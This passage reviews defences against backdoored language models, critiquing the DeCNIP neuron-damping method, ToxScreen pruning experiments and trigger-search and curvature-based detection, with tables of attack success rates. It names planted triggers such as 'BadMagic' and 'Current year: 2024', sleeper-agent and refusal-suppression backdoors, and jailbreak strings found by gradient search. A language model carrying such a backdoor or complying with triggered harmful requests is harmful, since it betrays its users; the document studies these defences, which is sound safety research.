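Here is how the rules treat six invented units with $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.25$, the settings for Llama-2-7B:

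| Unit | Harmless | Harmful | Baseline | Harmful, with string | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | Marked: up by 1.5, or 75% |
| B | 7.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 9.5 | Not marked: up by 1.5, but only 19% |
| C | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 | Marked: the sign flips, with a change of 1.5 |
| D | −1.8 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −6.0 | Not marked: negative both times |
| E | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | Not marked: falls without changing sign |
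| F | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Marked: up by 2, or 100% |

The string changes D and E more than the other units in the table, but the rules ignore both. The suppressed features that Zeng, Niu and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders suggest that real backdoors can involve units like E.

Neuron F shows a different problem: its activation on harmful requests is 4 with or without the string, so it responds to harmful content and not to the trigger. DeCNIP marks it anyway, because half of the baseline comes from harmless requests while all the triggered requests are harmful. Comparing harmful requests with and without the string would avoid this error. Li and colleagues' definition of a critical neuron requires its activation on triggered requests to differ from its activation on both harmful and harmless requests, but the algorithm checks only the average of the two.

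DeCNIP tests a gated neuron's two factors, the gate value and the second value, separately. It also tests units that are not neurons, namely every coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 such coordinates per layer, and all 11,008 neurons in the layer contribute to each of them.

Damping multiplies the weights that produce a marked unit by a factor $\alpha$. Suppose a neuron has a gate score of 4 and a second value of 2, so its activation is about 7.9. Damping the gate with $\alpha=0.1$ lowers the gate score to 0.4. SiLU turns this into 0.24, and the activation falls to 0.48, about 6% of its original value. Damping an output coordinate affects every neuron in the layer, because it shrinks that entry in each neuron's output vector.

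### Results on five models

Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each model:

- BadEdit, with the trigger "BadMagic"
- VPI, with "Discussing OpenAI"
- SleeperAgent, with "Current year: 2024"
- JailbreakEdit, with "cf"

VPI and SleeperAgent train the model, while JailbreakEdit and BadEdit edit its weights directly. However, several tables in the paper call the "BadMagic" attack BadNet, a name that normally means data poisoning, so it is unclear whether the tests include one weight-editing attack or two. This matters because Li and colleagues criticise earlier defences for neglecting weight-editing attacks.

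They tested the repaired models on 712 harmful requests from two collections that DeCNIP hadn't used. An attack succeeded only if one classifier judged the answer unsafe and another judged that it followed the request. These are the average ASRs over the four attacks, in per cent:

| Model | No defence | Generic pruning | PURE | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP, found strings | DeCNIP, planted triggers |
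|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.36 | 20.93 | 20.90 | 54.06 | 9.39 | 10.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08 | 37.02 | 58.89 | 52.67 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 30.01 | 25.56 | 14.38 | 2.05 | 4.43 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92 | 32.50 | 30.77 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 34.20 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mean | 65.18 | 29.86 | 31.83 | 22.61 | 2.90 | 2.52 |

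The 2.90% mean is probably slightly too low. The paper's detailed results list 2.08% for Qwen3-8B instead of 0.01%, and the individual figures for all five models average 3.35%. DeCNIP would still have the lowest mean by a wide margin.

Of the other defences, safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of safe answers, came closest to DeCNIP. It failed on the two Llama models but worked on the other three. The other defences seem to have been tested on the planted triggers, on which fine-tuning left an ASR of 2.05% on Gemma-2-9B and DeCNIP left 0.27%. DeCNIP's higher figure for that model, 4.43%, is for the strings that DeCNIP found, so it is probably not comparable with the 2.05%. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning had a slightly lower ASR than DeCNIP on the planted triggers, 1.22% against 1.46%, but it cut the share of problems solved on the coding test HumanEval from 74.76%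 to 0.43%. After DeCNIP, the model still solved 73.36%.

The comparison with other pruning methods is less informative. The generic method comes from research on making models more efficient, and PURE, which prunes attention heads, was designed for BERT classifiers. Both damaged the chat models badly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the HumanEval score fell from 49% to 2% after generic pruning and to below 1% after PURE. This shows that these methods transfer poorly to chat models, so a modest improvement on them would not have been much of an achievement for DeCNIP.

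Li and colleagues report that DeCNIP kept about 97% of the models' performance, averaged over HumanEval, the conversation test MT-Bench, and a set of everyday instructions. The loss was largest in conversation, where Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score fell by 8%, from 7.89 to 7.24.

They also repaired Llama-2-70B-Chat, lowering its average ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%, but they give no performance scores for this model. Fine-tuning reached a very low ASR on Qwen2.5-7B but ruined its coding, so the ASR alone can't show that the 70-billion-parameter model remained useful.

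### The marked units also do ordinary work

The paper gives two values for the damping factor. Its table of settings lists 0.01, but its test of different factors calls 0.1 the default. The results for 0.1 match the main results exactly, so 0.1 is almost certainly the value that Li and colleagues used. A defender who copied the other value would wreck the model, as these results for the VPI backdoor show. Each cell gives ASR and then HumanEval score, in per cent:

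| Damping factor | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 86.53 / 48.90 | 26.53 / 60.37 | 78.47 / 80.98 |
| 0.5 | 15.28 / 48.76 | 15.00 / 59.17 | 68.47 / 80.24 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 / 48.52 | 8.61 / 59.05 | 41.67 / 79.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 / 47.92 | 4.75 / 57.36 | 4.72 / 79.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 / 4.51 | 4.72 / 12.68 | 2.36 / 1.34 |
| 0 (pruning) | 0.14 / 0.49 | 4.17 / 1.59 | 0.42 / 0.85 |

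Pruning the marked units outright leaves all three models almost unable to program, even though these were only 0.07% of the units in Qwen3-8B. At least some of the marked units are therefore essential to ordinary behaviour, whether or not they are polysemantic. This means the backdoor isn't confined to neurons that stay idle on clean inputs, contrary to what the early work on image classifiers suggested.

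The model's ability to code also disappears suddenly. Multiplying each marked weight by 0.1 does almost no harm, but multiplying it by 0.01 destroys the ability. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found similarly sudden failures in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, where they looked for the smallest set of units whose removal makes a model collapse. Zeroing five units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 10.9 to about 1.5 million. In a model with 70 billion parameters, "Paris" was still the top answer to a question about the capital of France after two critical units were removed, but it ranked 30,698th after a third was removed. Qin and colleagues found these units mainly in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream.

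DeCNIP may have marked some such units among its output coordinates, and normalisation could then explain the cliff. Suppose a layer writes 1,000 to one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional stream whose other entries are around 1. The large coordinate dominates, because the others have a combined length of only 64. It still dominates when damped by a factor of 0.1, which leaves 100, but a factor of 0.01 leaves 10, and after normalisation later layers receive a completely different vector. Nobody has checked whether this happened. A large value alone does not make a unit critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that zeroing certain known weights makes models collapse, but zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect in five other models.

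DeCNIP would be weak evidence about compromised neurons if most of its effect came from damping the output coordinates. Li and colleagues tested this on the "BadMagic" backdoor by leaving out one kind of unit at a time. Without damping the output coordinates, the ASR rose from 5.14% to 9.00% in Llama-2-7B and from 0.42% to 11.08% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with over 80% in both models before any defence. It stayed below 4% in the other three models. Damping only values inside neurons therefore produced most of the reduction in ASR, and performance stayed about the same. This is the paper's best evidence that neuron-level repair can work in a gated language model.

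### Triggers or jailbreaks

The strings that DeCNIP found don't resemble the planted triggers. It found "! grpc!" for "BadMagic" in Llama-3.1-8B and "import Biblioth initialize" for "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama-2-7B. The strings worked about as well as the planted triggers. In Llama-2-7B, their average ASR was 80.34%, compared with 82.36% for the planted triggers, and in Qwen3-8B it was 67.19%, compared with 64.55%. In Gemma-2-9B with the SleeperAgent backdoor, one string reached 56.67%, compared with 36.94% for the planted trigger.

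This similarity is partly due to the method, because the search saved only strings with at least 90% of the original trigger's ASR. A real defender wouldn't know that ASR, although the defender isn't supposed to need the trigger under the paper's threat model.

The strings may be ordinary jailbreaks, which might also work on the original model. Hughes and colleagues found that gradient searches on their backdoored models produced generic jailbreak strings and never the planted triggers. *CROW*, a 2024 paper on one of the rival defences, reports GCG attacks on a Llama-2-7B-Chat without a backdoor. The attacks succeeded 63% of the time before the CROW repair and 29% after it was applied at its strongest setting. The success rate of searched strings can therefore fall sharply even when there is no backdoor to remove.

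Two of DeCNIP's results suggest that the strings are at least partly related to the backdoors. One is that their success rate depended on the attack. In Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 78% with the VPI backdoor but only 30% with JailbreakEdit. A jailbreak that exploited only the original model's weaknesses should have worked about equally well in both. But the VPI attack trains the model on harmful answers, which may weaken its refusals in general, so the attack could make a string more effective even if the string doesn't act through the trigger detector.

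The repair also lowered the average ASR of the planted triggers to 2.52%. This result matters most to a defender, who needs the repair to work on a trigger that the search didn't find. However, it doesn't show that the search recovered the backdoor's mechanism. A planted trigger and a jailbreak both have to make the model comply instead of refusing, and they may do so through the same later neurons, in which case damping those neurons would stop both.

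### What happens without the trigger

Li and colleagues list three goals for a repaired model: it should perform normally on harmless requests, refuse harmful requests that contain the trigger, and still refuse harmful requests without the trigger. They report no results for the third goal, either before or after the repair.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested similar attacks in *BackdoorLLM*. Without the trigger, backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 35% of harmful requests for BadNets, 38% for VPI and 32% for Sleeper, compared with 21% for the unmodified model. In an early experiment in the DeCNIP paper, fragments of the triggers also produced harmful answers. "BadMag" worked on 66% of requests, which suggests that the backdoor responds to variants. But "gic" reached only 32% and "Cur" 30%, and the model might have complied that often with no trigger. The comparison is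 loose because the two groups trained their backdoors and judged the answers differently.

In the same benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, complied with about a third of harmful requests without a trigger, whether or not it had a backdoor. After DeCNIP, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.18% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Stricter judging could explain part of this gap, but damping may also have made the model refuse more in general, or made it worse at writing about harmful subjects. This could happen if DeCNIP damped units like F in the example above, which respond to harmful content. Either effect would lower the ASR without removing the backdoor. The performance tests would probably not detect either effect, since they contain ordinary questions and not harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

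Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender already knows the trigger, and edit a direction in the residual stream instead of choosing neurons. In each layer they edit, they find the direction $b$ that separates triggered from ordinary responses, and four directions $R$ that the model uses for refusal. They then change each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream:

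$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b$$

The new matrix's output has no component along $b$, because $b^\top u=\lVert u\rVert^2$, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged, because $R^\top u=0$. A further correction compensates for changes caused by edits to earlier layers.

To test whether $R$ was needed, Kim and colleagues used a version of Gemma-3-4B that insults the user when the trigger is present. Removing $b$ alone lowered the ASR to 5.5% but increased the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting the four refusal directions limited the increase to about 6 points. Across six backdoors, the full method lowered the average ASR from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. After the repair, the planted behaviour appeared without the trigger about 1% of the time. None of the backdoors made a model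 comply with harmful requests, so these figures can't be used to rank NEEDLE against DeCNIP. But they show that a repair can reduce the ASR to almost nothing while changing how a model treats harmful requests without the trigger.

### DeCNIP as a detector

Li and colleagues describe the search for strings as a detection method, but they never ran it on a model without a backdoor. The method as specified can't be run on one, because its threshold depends on the attack success rate of a planted trigger. A defender would have to choose a fixed threshold instead. At 50%, only one of the nine strings found in Gemma-2-9B would have qualified on the test requests. A threshold of 20% would admit nearly all nine, but it might also flag many clean models that are easy to jailbreak.

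Earlier trigger searches have similar weaknesses. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, argues that none of several earlier methods had been shown to recover the true trigger, and that most need models known to be clean to choose their settings. A defender who has a suitable clean model could use it instead of the suspect one.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has the kind of evidence that DeCNIP lacks. The 2026 paper *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

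## A pruning test on language models with known backdoors

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on only one kind of planted behaviour, and never on a model without a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models that covers four behaviours. Each configuration also has a matched control, the same model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. They used the collection to test an assumption behind most pruning defences since 2018, that a backdoor takes up a smaller part of a network than general ability does.

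### The models

The four planted behaviours are:

- complying with harmful requests (refusal suppression)
- labelling harmful messages "safe" (misclassification)
- answering ordinary questions in a gloomy, dramatic tone (sentiment steering)
- describing Elon Musk negatively whenever Musk comes up (entity steering)

The triggers include "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and a rewrite of the prompt in Gen-Z slang. Entity steering needs no added trigger, because any discussion of Musk activates it. The table gives the ASR of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in per cent, with the trigger and then without it:

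| Model | Refusal suppression | Misclassification | Sentiment steering | Entity steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 / 11 | 100 / 13 | 83 / 2 | 95 / 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 85 / 1 | 63 / 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 5 / 2 | 92 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 / 23 | 15 / 1 | 71 / 1 | 97 / 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 / 45 | 70 / 0 | 75 / 3 | 55 / 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 / 0 | 96 / 8 | 8 / 1 | 100 / 0 |

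Some of the backdoors barely worked. For example, sentiment steering failed in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, and misclassification mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B. An average over all the models therefore combines strong backdoors with ones that had little effect.

The defender in ToxScreen has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, trigger or clean copy of the model. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post that accompanies the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the behaviour because any chat model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For instance, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it answer in Spanish. A search for every such rule would produce mostly false alarms.

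### Removing half of a model

Hughes and colleagues expected general ability to be spread redundantly over many components, because a model learns it from varied data. They expected a backdoor to form a small circuit, because the attacker teaches it with a narrow set of examples. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first. They tried five strategies:

- removing whole attention heads
- removing whole MLP layers
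- setting the smallest weights in the entire model to zero
- setting the smallest weights in each layer to zero
- setting randomly chosen weights to zero

They applied each strategy at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%, where sparsity is the share removed. They then measured the ASR and the accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

At 50% sparsity, removing attention heads cut the average attack success rate for refusal suppression from about 21% to 10%, and removing MLP layers cut it to about 7%. MMLU accuracy was still 0.43 to 0.45, roughly 75% of its original value. Hughes and colleagues concluded that refusal suppression uses a sparser circuit than the knowledge that MMLU tests.

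For sentiment steering, the same kind of pruning cut the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. The researchers considered the two drops comparable and concluded that the hypothesis fails for sentiment steering.

These two conclusions rest on different standards. In both cases MMLU accuracy fell by about a quarter and the ASR fell by much more, so by the standard that Hughes and colleagues applied to refusal, the sentiment backdoor was also easier to remove than general ability.

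But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 0.25. A fairer measure counts only the accuracy above that level. If $m_0$ is the accuracy before pruning and $m$ the accuracy after, then

$$\text{share of ability lost}=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0-0.25}$$

For sentiment steering this is $0.14/0.33$, or 42%, instead of 24%. For refusal suppression, the calculation below also uses a starting accuracy of 0.58, which fits the figure of 75%:

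| Backdoor and parts removed | ASR | Share of ASR lost | MMLU after | MMLU lost, measured from zero | MMLU lost, measured from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, heads | 21% to 10% | 52% | 0.43–0.45 | 22–26% | 39–45% |
| Refusal suppression, MLP layers | 21% to 7% | 67% | 0.43–0.45 | 22–26% | 39–45% |
| Refusal suppression, single weights | 21% to 2% | 90% | 0.30 | 48% | 85% |
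| Sentiment steering, heads or MLP layers | 46% to 26% | 43% | 0.44 | 24% | 42% |

Measured this way, the sentiment backdoor and general ability declined almost equally, which supports Hughes and colleagues' use of the word "comparable". The same measure weakens their case for refusal suppression. When they removed heads, the backdoor lost only 7 to 13 percentage points more than general ability did, a small gap for figures this approximate. Removing individual weights nearly eliminated the backdoor, but also most of the model's knowledge. The result for MLP layers is still fairly clear, with a gap of 22 to 28 points.

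The ASR needs a similar correction, because these models also comply with some harmful requests without the trigger. For the six refusal backdoors in the first table, the untriggered rate averages 15.5%. The pruning experiment started from an ASR of 21%, so the trigger may account for only a small part of that figure. Hughes and colleagues give no untriggered rate for the pruned models, so the fall to 10% could mean that pruning removed the backdoor, or that it made the models worse at answering harmful requests of any kind.

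### What the experiment can show about location

Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that a backdoor is localised. If a defender removes half of a model's heads at random, a backdoor that depends on a single head survives half the time. One that needs four particular heads is spread more widely but survives only one time in 16 ($0.5^4$). One that can use either of two heads survives about three times in four. A backdoor may disappear quickly under this kind of pruning because no other components can replace those removed. Hughes and colleagues don't explain how they chose the heads and MLP layers, but the same reasoning applies to any choice unrelated to the backdoor.

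None of the five strategies used a compromised-neuron score, so the experiment doesn't test ABS or DeCNIP. These results also come from removing half of the heads, layers or weights, whereas DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of a model's units. Results at 10% sparsity would be more relevant to a claim about small circuits, but Hughes and colleagues discuss only the results at 50% and 90%.

Causal tracing is better suited to locating a backdoor, but it requires the trigger. Hughes and colleagues had the triggers for all 800 models, so they could have traced the backdoors first and then checked whether any score computed without the trigger identified the same parts.

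### Can a broken model count as negative?

At 90% sparsity, the attack success rate for sentiment steering rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU accuracy fell to 0.24, which is chance level. Hughes and colleagues write that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger as the model degrades, but a mistake by the judge seems a more likely explanation for the rise.

Their usual judge for sentiment is another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its instructions define strong negative sentiment as "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic", as opposed to calm, neutral or professional. The judge must answer yes or no. A model that has lost 90% of its weights probably produces repetitive or meaningless text, which is not calm or professional, and the judge has no way to mark it as unreadable. If the judge tends to answer yes to such text, the ASR will rise as the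 model breaks. (The judge for entity steering has an extra option for answers that don't discuss Musk, so it is less exposed to this error.)

Damage probably has the opposite effect on the score for refusal suppression, because a classifier checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request, and meaningless text doesn't. Heavy pruning could therefore make refusal backdoors seem to vanish and sentiment backdoors seem to grow, even if both were equally localised. At 50% sparsity the sentiment ASR fell, so this error can't explain the whole difference between the two behaviours.

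The matched controls, which never had a backdoor, would show whether the rise is related to the backdoor. If a pruned control also gets a "negative" score on 60% to 80% of prompts, the rise is unrelated. Running the pruned backdoored models without the trigger would also help.

Another ToxScreen experiment gives some independent evidence that the two behaviours differ. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoors while penalising any change in the model's activations and outputs on clean inputs, as an attacker might do to evade tests that look for such changes. Excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which this training ruined, sentiment steering still reached an average ASR of about 68%. Refusal suppression reached only about 9%, against 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. Suppressing refusal seems to require changes that also appear on clean inputs, at least with this training method, while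 sentiment steering can work with nearly normal activations.

### Pruning in other benchmarks

Several other groups have pruned backdoored chat models with Wanda, a method designed to make language models smaller. Wanda scores the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ by

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ on a sample of ordinary text. It removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight scores low if it is small or if its input is quiet on ordinary text, so Wanda is a distant relative of the dormancy test, applied to weights instead of neurons.

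In the BackdoorLLM benchmark, Li and colleagues applied Wanda to Llama-2-7B-Chat and removed four of every eight weights. They tested backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, and others that make it comply with harmful ones. The second kind corresponds to refusal suppression in ToxScreen. MTBA uses one of three triggers at a time, and CTBA uses all three together. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

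| Attack | Forced refusal, before | Forced refusal, pruned | Harmful compliance, before (defence results) | Harmful compliance, before (attack results) | Harmful compliance, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| VPI | 99.0 | 29.5 | 95.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Sleeper | 54.9 | 3.5 | 98.8 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| MTBA | 89.9 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 85.9 |
| CTBA | 82.2 | 48.5 | 98.9 | 84.9 | 90.9 |
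| Average | 84.1 | 27.2 | 96.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

The table has two "before" columns for harmful compliance because the benchmark gives two sets of figures. According to its defence results, pruning cut the average from 96.1% to 85.7%. But that 96.1% and the five figures it averages are identical to the benchmark's results for a different backdoor, which makes the model misclassify film reviews. Li and colleagues probably copied the wrong column. The benchmark's other figures for harmful compliance average 84.2% before pruning, so pruning apparently did not lower the average.

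Pruning weakened forced refusal, but it also raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9, meaning the model became noticeably worse at predicting text. Li and colleagues suggest that forced refusal is easier to remove because its output is always nearly the same sentence, whereas harmful answers vary. That is plausible, but a fixed sentence also makes it easier to lower the ASR by accident, as happened when the repaired Llama-2 began its refusals with "We are sorry".

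Pruning at least halved harmful compliance in ToxScreen but left it unchanged in BackdoorLLM. The backdoors in ToxScreen were much weaker on average, at 21% against 84%, and weak backdoors may be easier to disrupt. The pruning methods also differ, since Wanda tries to spare the weights that matter most on ordinary text. Together, the two benchmarks don't support a general rule that refusal suppression is localised.

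In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same pruning method against two subtler behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Some backdoors made the model recommend McDonald's when asked about fast food, and others made it claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. Pruning lowered the ASR from at least 94% to between 66% and 75% for the recommendations and between 73% and 89% for the false claim. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well. The researchers were presenting an attack, so they had little reason to tune the defences carefully.

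These results fit the one for sentiment steering, in that backdoors that change opinions or claims were hard to prune away. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with a defence that retrains the model instead of pruning it. The paper attributes the loss of general ability after retraining to the backdoor training, which may have improved useful behaviour through the same weights.

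*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, testing Wanda and fine-pruning on GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The models sorted Twitter messages by emotion in one task, and five attacks made them choose the wrong label. Wanda left an ASR between 42% and 80% in all 15 combinations of model and attack. Fine-tuning alone left a lower ASR than fine-pruning in 12 of the 15 combinations, much as it had in image classifiers.

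The exceptions include CBA, which needs several triggers at once. Fine-tuning left its ASR at 100% in Llama-2 and 96% in DeepSeek-R1, while fine-pruning cut it to 14% and 37%. So pruning can lower ASR where fine-tuning alone leaves it high, although nobody has traced which neurons were responsible.

Chen and colleagues' results for chat models also show that the ASR can be misleading by itself. The DTBA attack spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. In DeepSeek-R1, Wanda cut the attack's ASR from 75% to 30%, but the model's score on clean conversations fell from 74% to 14%. Fine-pruning kept the clean score at 74%, but the ASR rose to 85%. In Llama-2, however, fine-pruning reduced the same attack's ASR from 38% to 3.5% and lowered the clean score by only 1.5 points.

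Pruning a model from an untrusted source also carries a risk. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes models that seem harmless when downloaded and misbehave only after the user prunes them, so that pruning acts as the trigger.

### Jailbreak strings and planted triggers

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a defender could find the triggers. They used GCG, the gradient search from which DeCNIP's search derives, to look for five tokens that make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is". A variant of the search also pushed the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal. Both searches found only general jailbreak strings, not the planted trigger.

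The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 had already produced the same pattern under easier conditions. Contestants knew the exact text that each trigger was supposed to produce, and the organisers revealed the triggers for 20 of the 100 texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the two scores. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings resemble the planted triggers. REASR, which has a different meaning here than in ABS, measures how closely the model's output matches the target text:

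$$\text{REASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(G_i,T_i)$$

Here $G_i$ is the text the model generates after a submitted string, $T_i$ is the target text, and BLEU is a standard measure of overlap between two texts. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best GCG run scored 0.987 for REASR but only 0.167 for recall. Random strings score about 0.14 for recall, because short pieces of text match by chance. Finding a string that reproduces a backdoor's effect is therefore very weak evidence that the defender has found the backdoor's trigger.

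Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and ranked them all by ASR. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and among the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a real trigger may be a phrase that no list of single tokens contains.

Some models were also so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out from other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B with refusal suppression, the median non-trigger token had an ASR of 53%. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is already suspicious, so a defender could reject it without knowing the trigger. A defender could also reject a model for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, on which backdoored models differed from their matched controls by up to ten percentage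 points.

### Separating them by curvature

To tell planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how an input affects the connection between the model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They start with a refusal score,

$$B(\theta,x)=h(\theta,x)\cdot\hat d$$

where $\theta$ is the weights of the last few layers, $x$ the input, $h$ the residual stream at a chosen position and $\hat d$ the refusal direction. They then compute the mixed second derivative of $B$ and take its largest stretching factor, $\sigma_1$:

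$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\lVert M\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with string } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})}$$

A low $\rho$ means that the string weakens the connection.

In a made-up example with one weight and one input, the refusal score is $B=\theta x$, with $\theta=2$ and $x=3$, so $B=6$. A jailbreak subtracts 5.4, which gives $B=\theta x-5.4=0.6$. A trigger weakens the input's effect on refusal, which gives $B=0.1\,\theta x=0.6$. The model complies equally readily in both cases because the scores are the same, but the mixed derivative is still 1 for the jailbreak and only 0.1 for the trigger.

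In ToxScreen, most of the misleading tokens with a high ASR had a $\rho$ above 0.8, while the planted triggers were mostly below 0.8. In the accompanying post, a vocabulary scan that combined this measure with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison favours the scan because it only has to choose from a list, while the gradient searches have to build a string. The published plot also covers only backdoored models, and Hughes and colleagues don't report how often ordinary tokens in a clean model fall below 0.8, which a defender would need to know. They also use two different cut-offs, 0.7 in describing the method and 0.8 in the results.

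The measure may respond to a concept instead of a particular phrase. In a Llama-3.1-8B with a "Joe Biden" trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97% and a $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. This mostly helps defenders, because the search can succeed without the exact trigger.

The idea builds on *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. The losses on clean inputs tend to rise and fall together, while the loss on a triggered input does not follow the same pattern. In language models, this difference separated triggered inputs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98 or more for several kinds of backdoor.

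Their explanation is that a backdoor must not disturb clean predictions, so it has to depend on flat directions, combinations of weight changes that barely affect the loss on clean inputs. Such a combination can involve every weight in the model. A backdoor could therefore be clearly separate from ordinary behaviour in this sense but spread over too many neurons, heads and layers for any pruning rule to isolate it.
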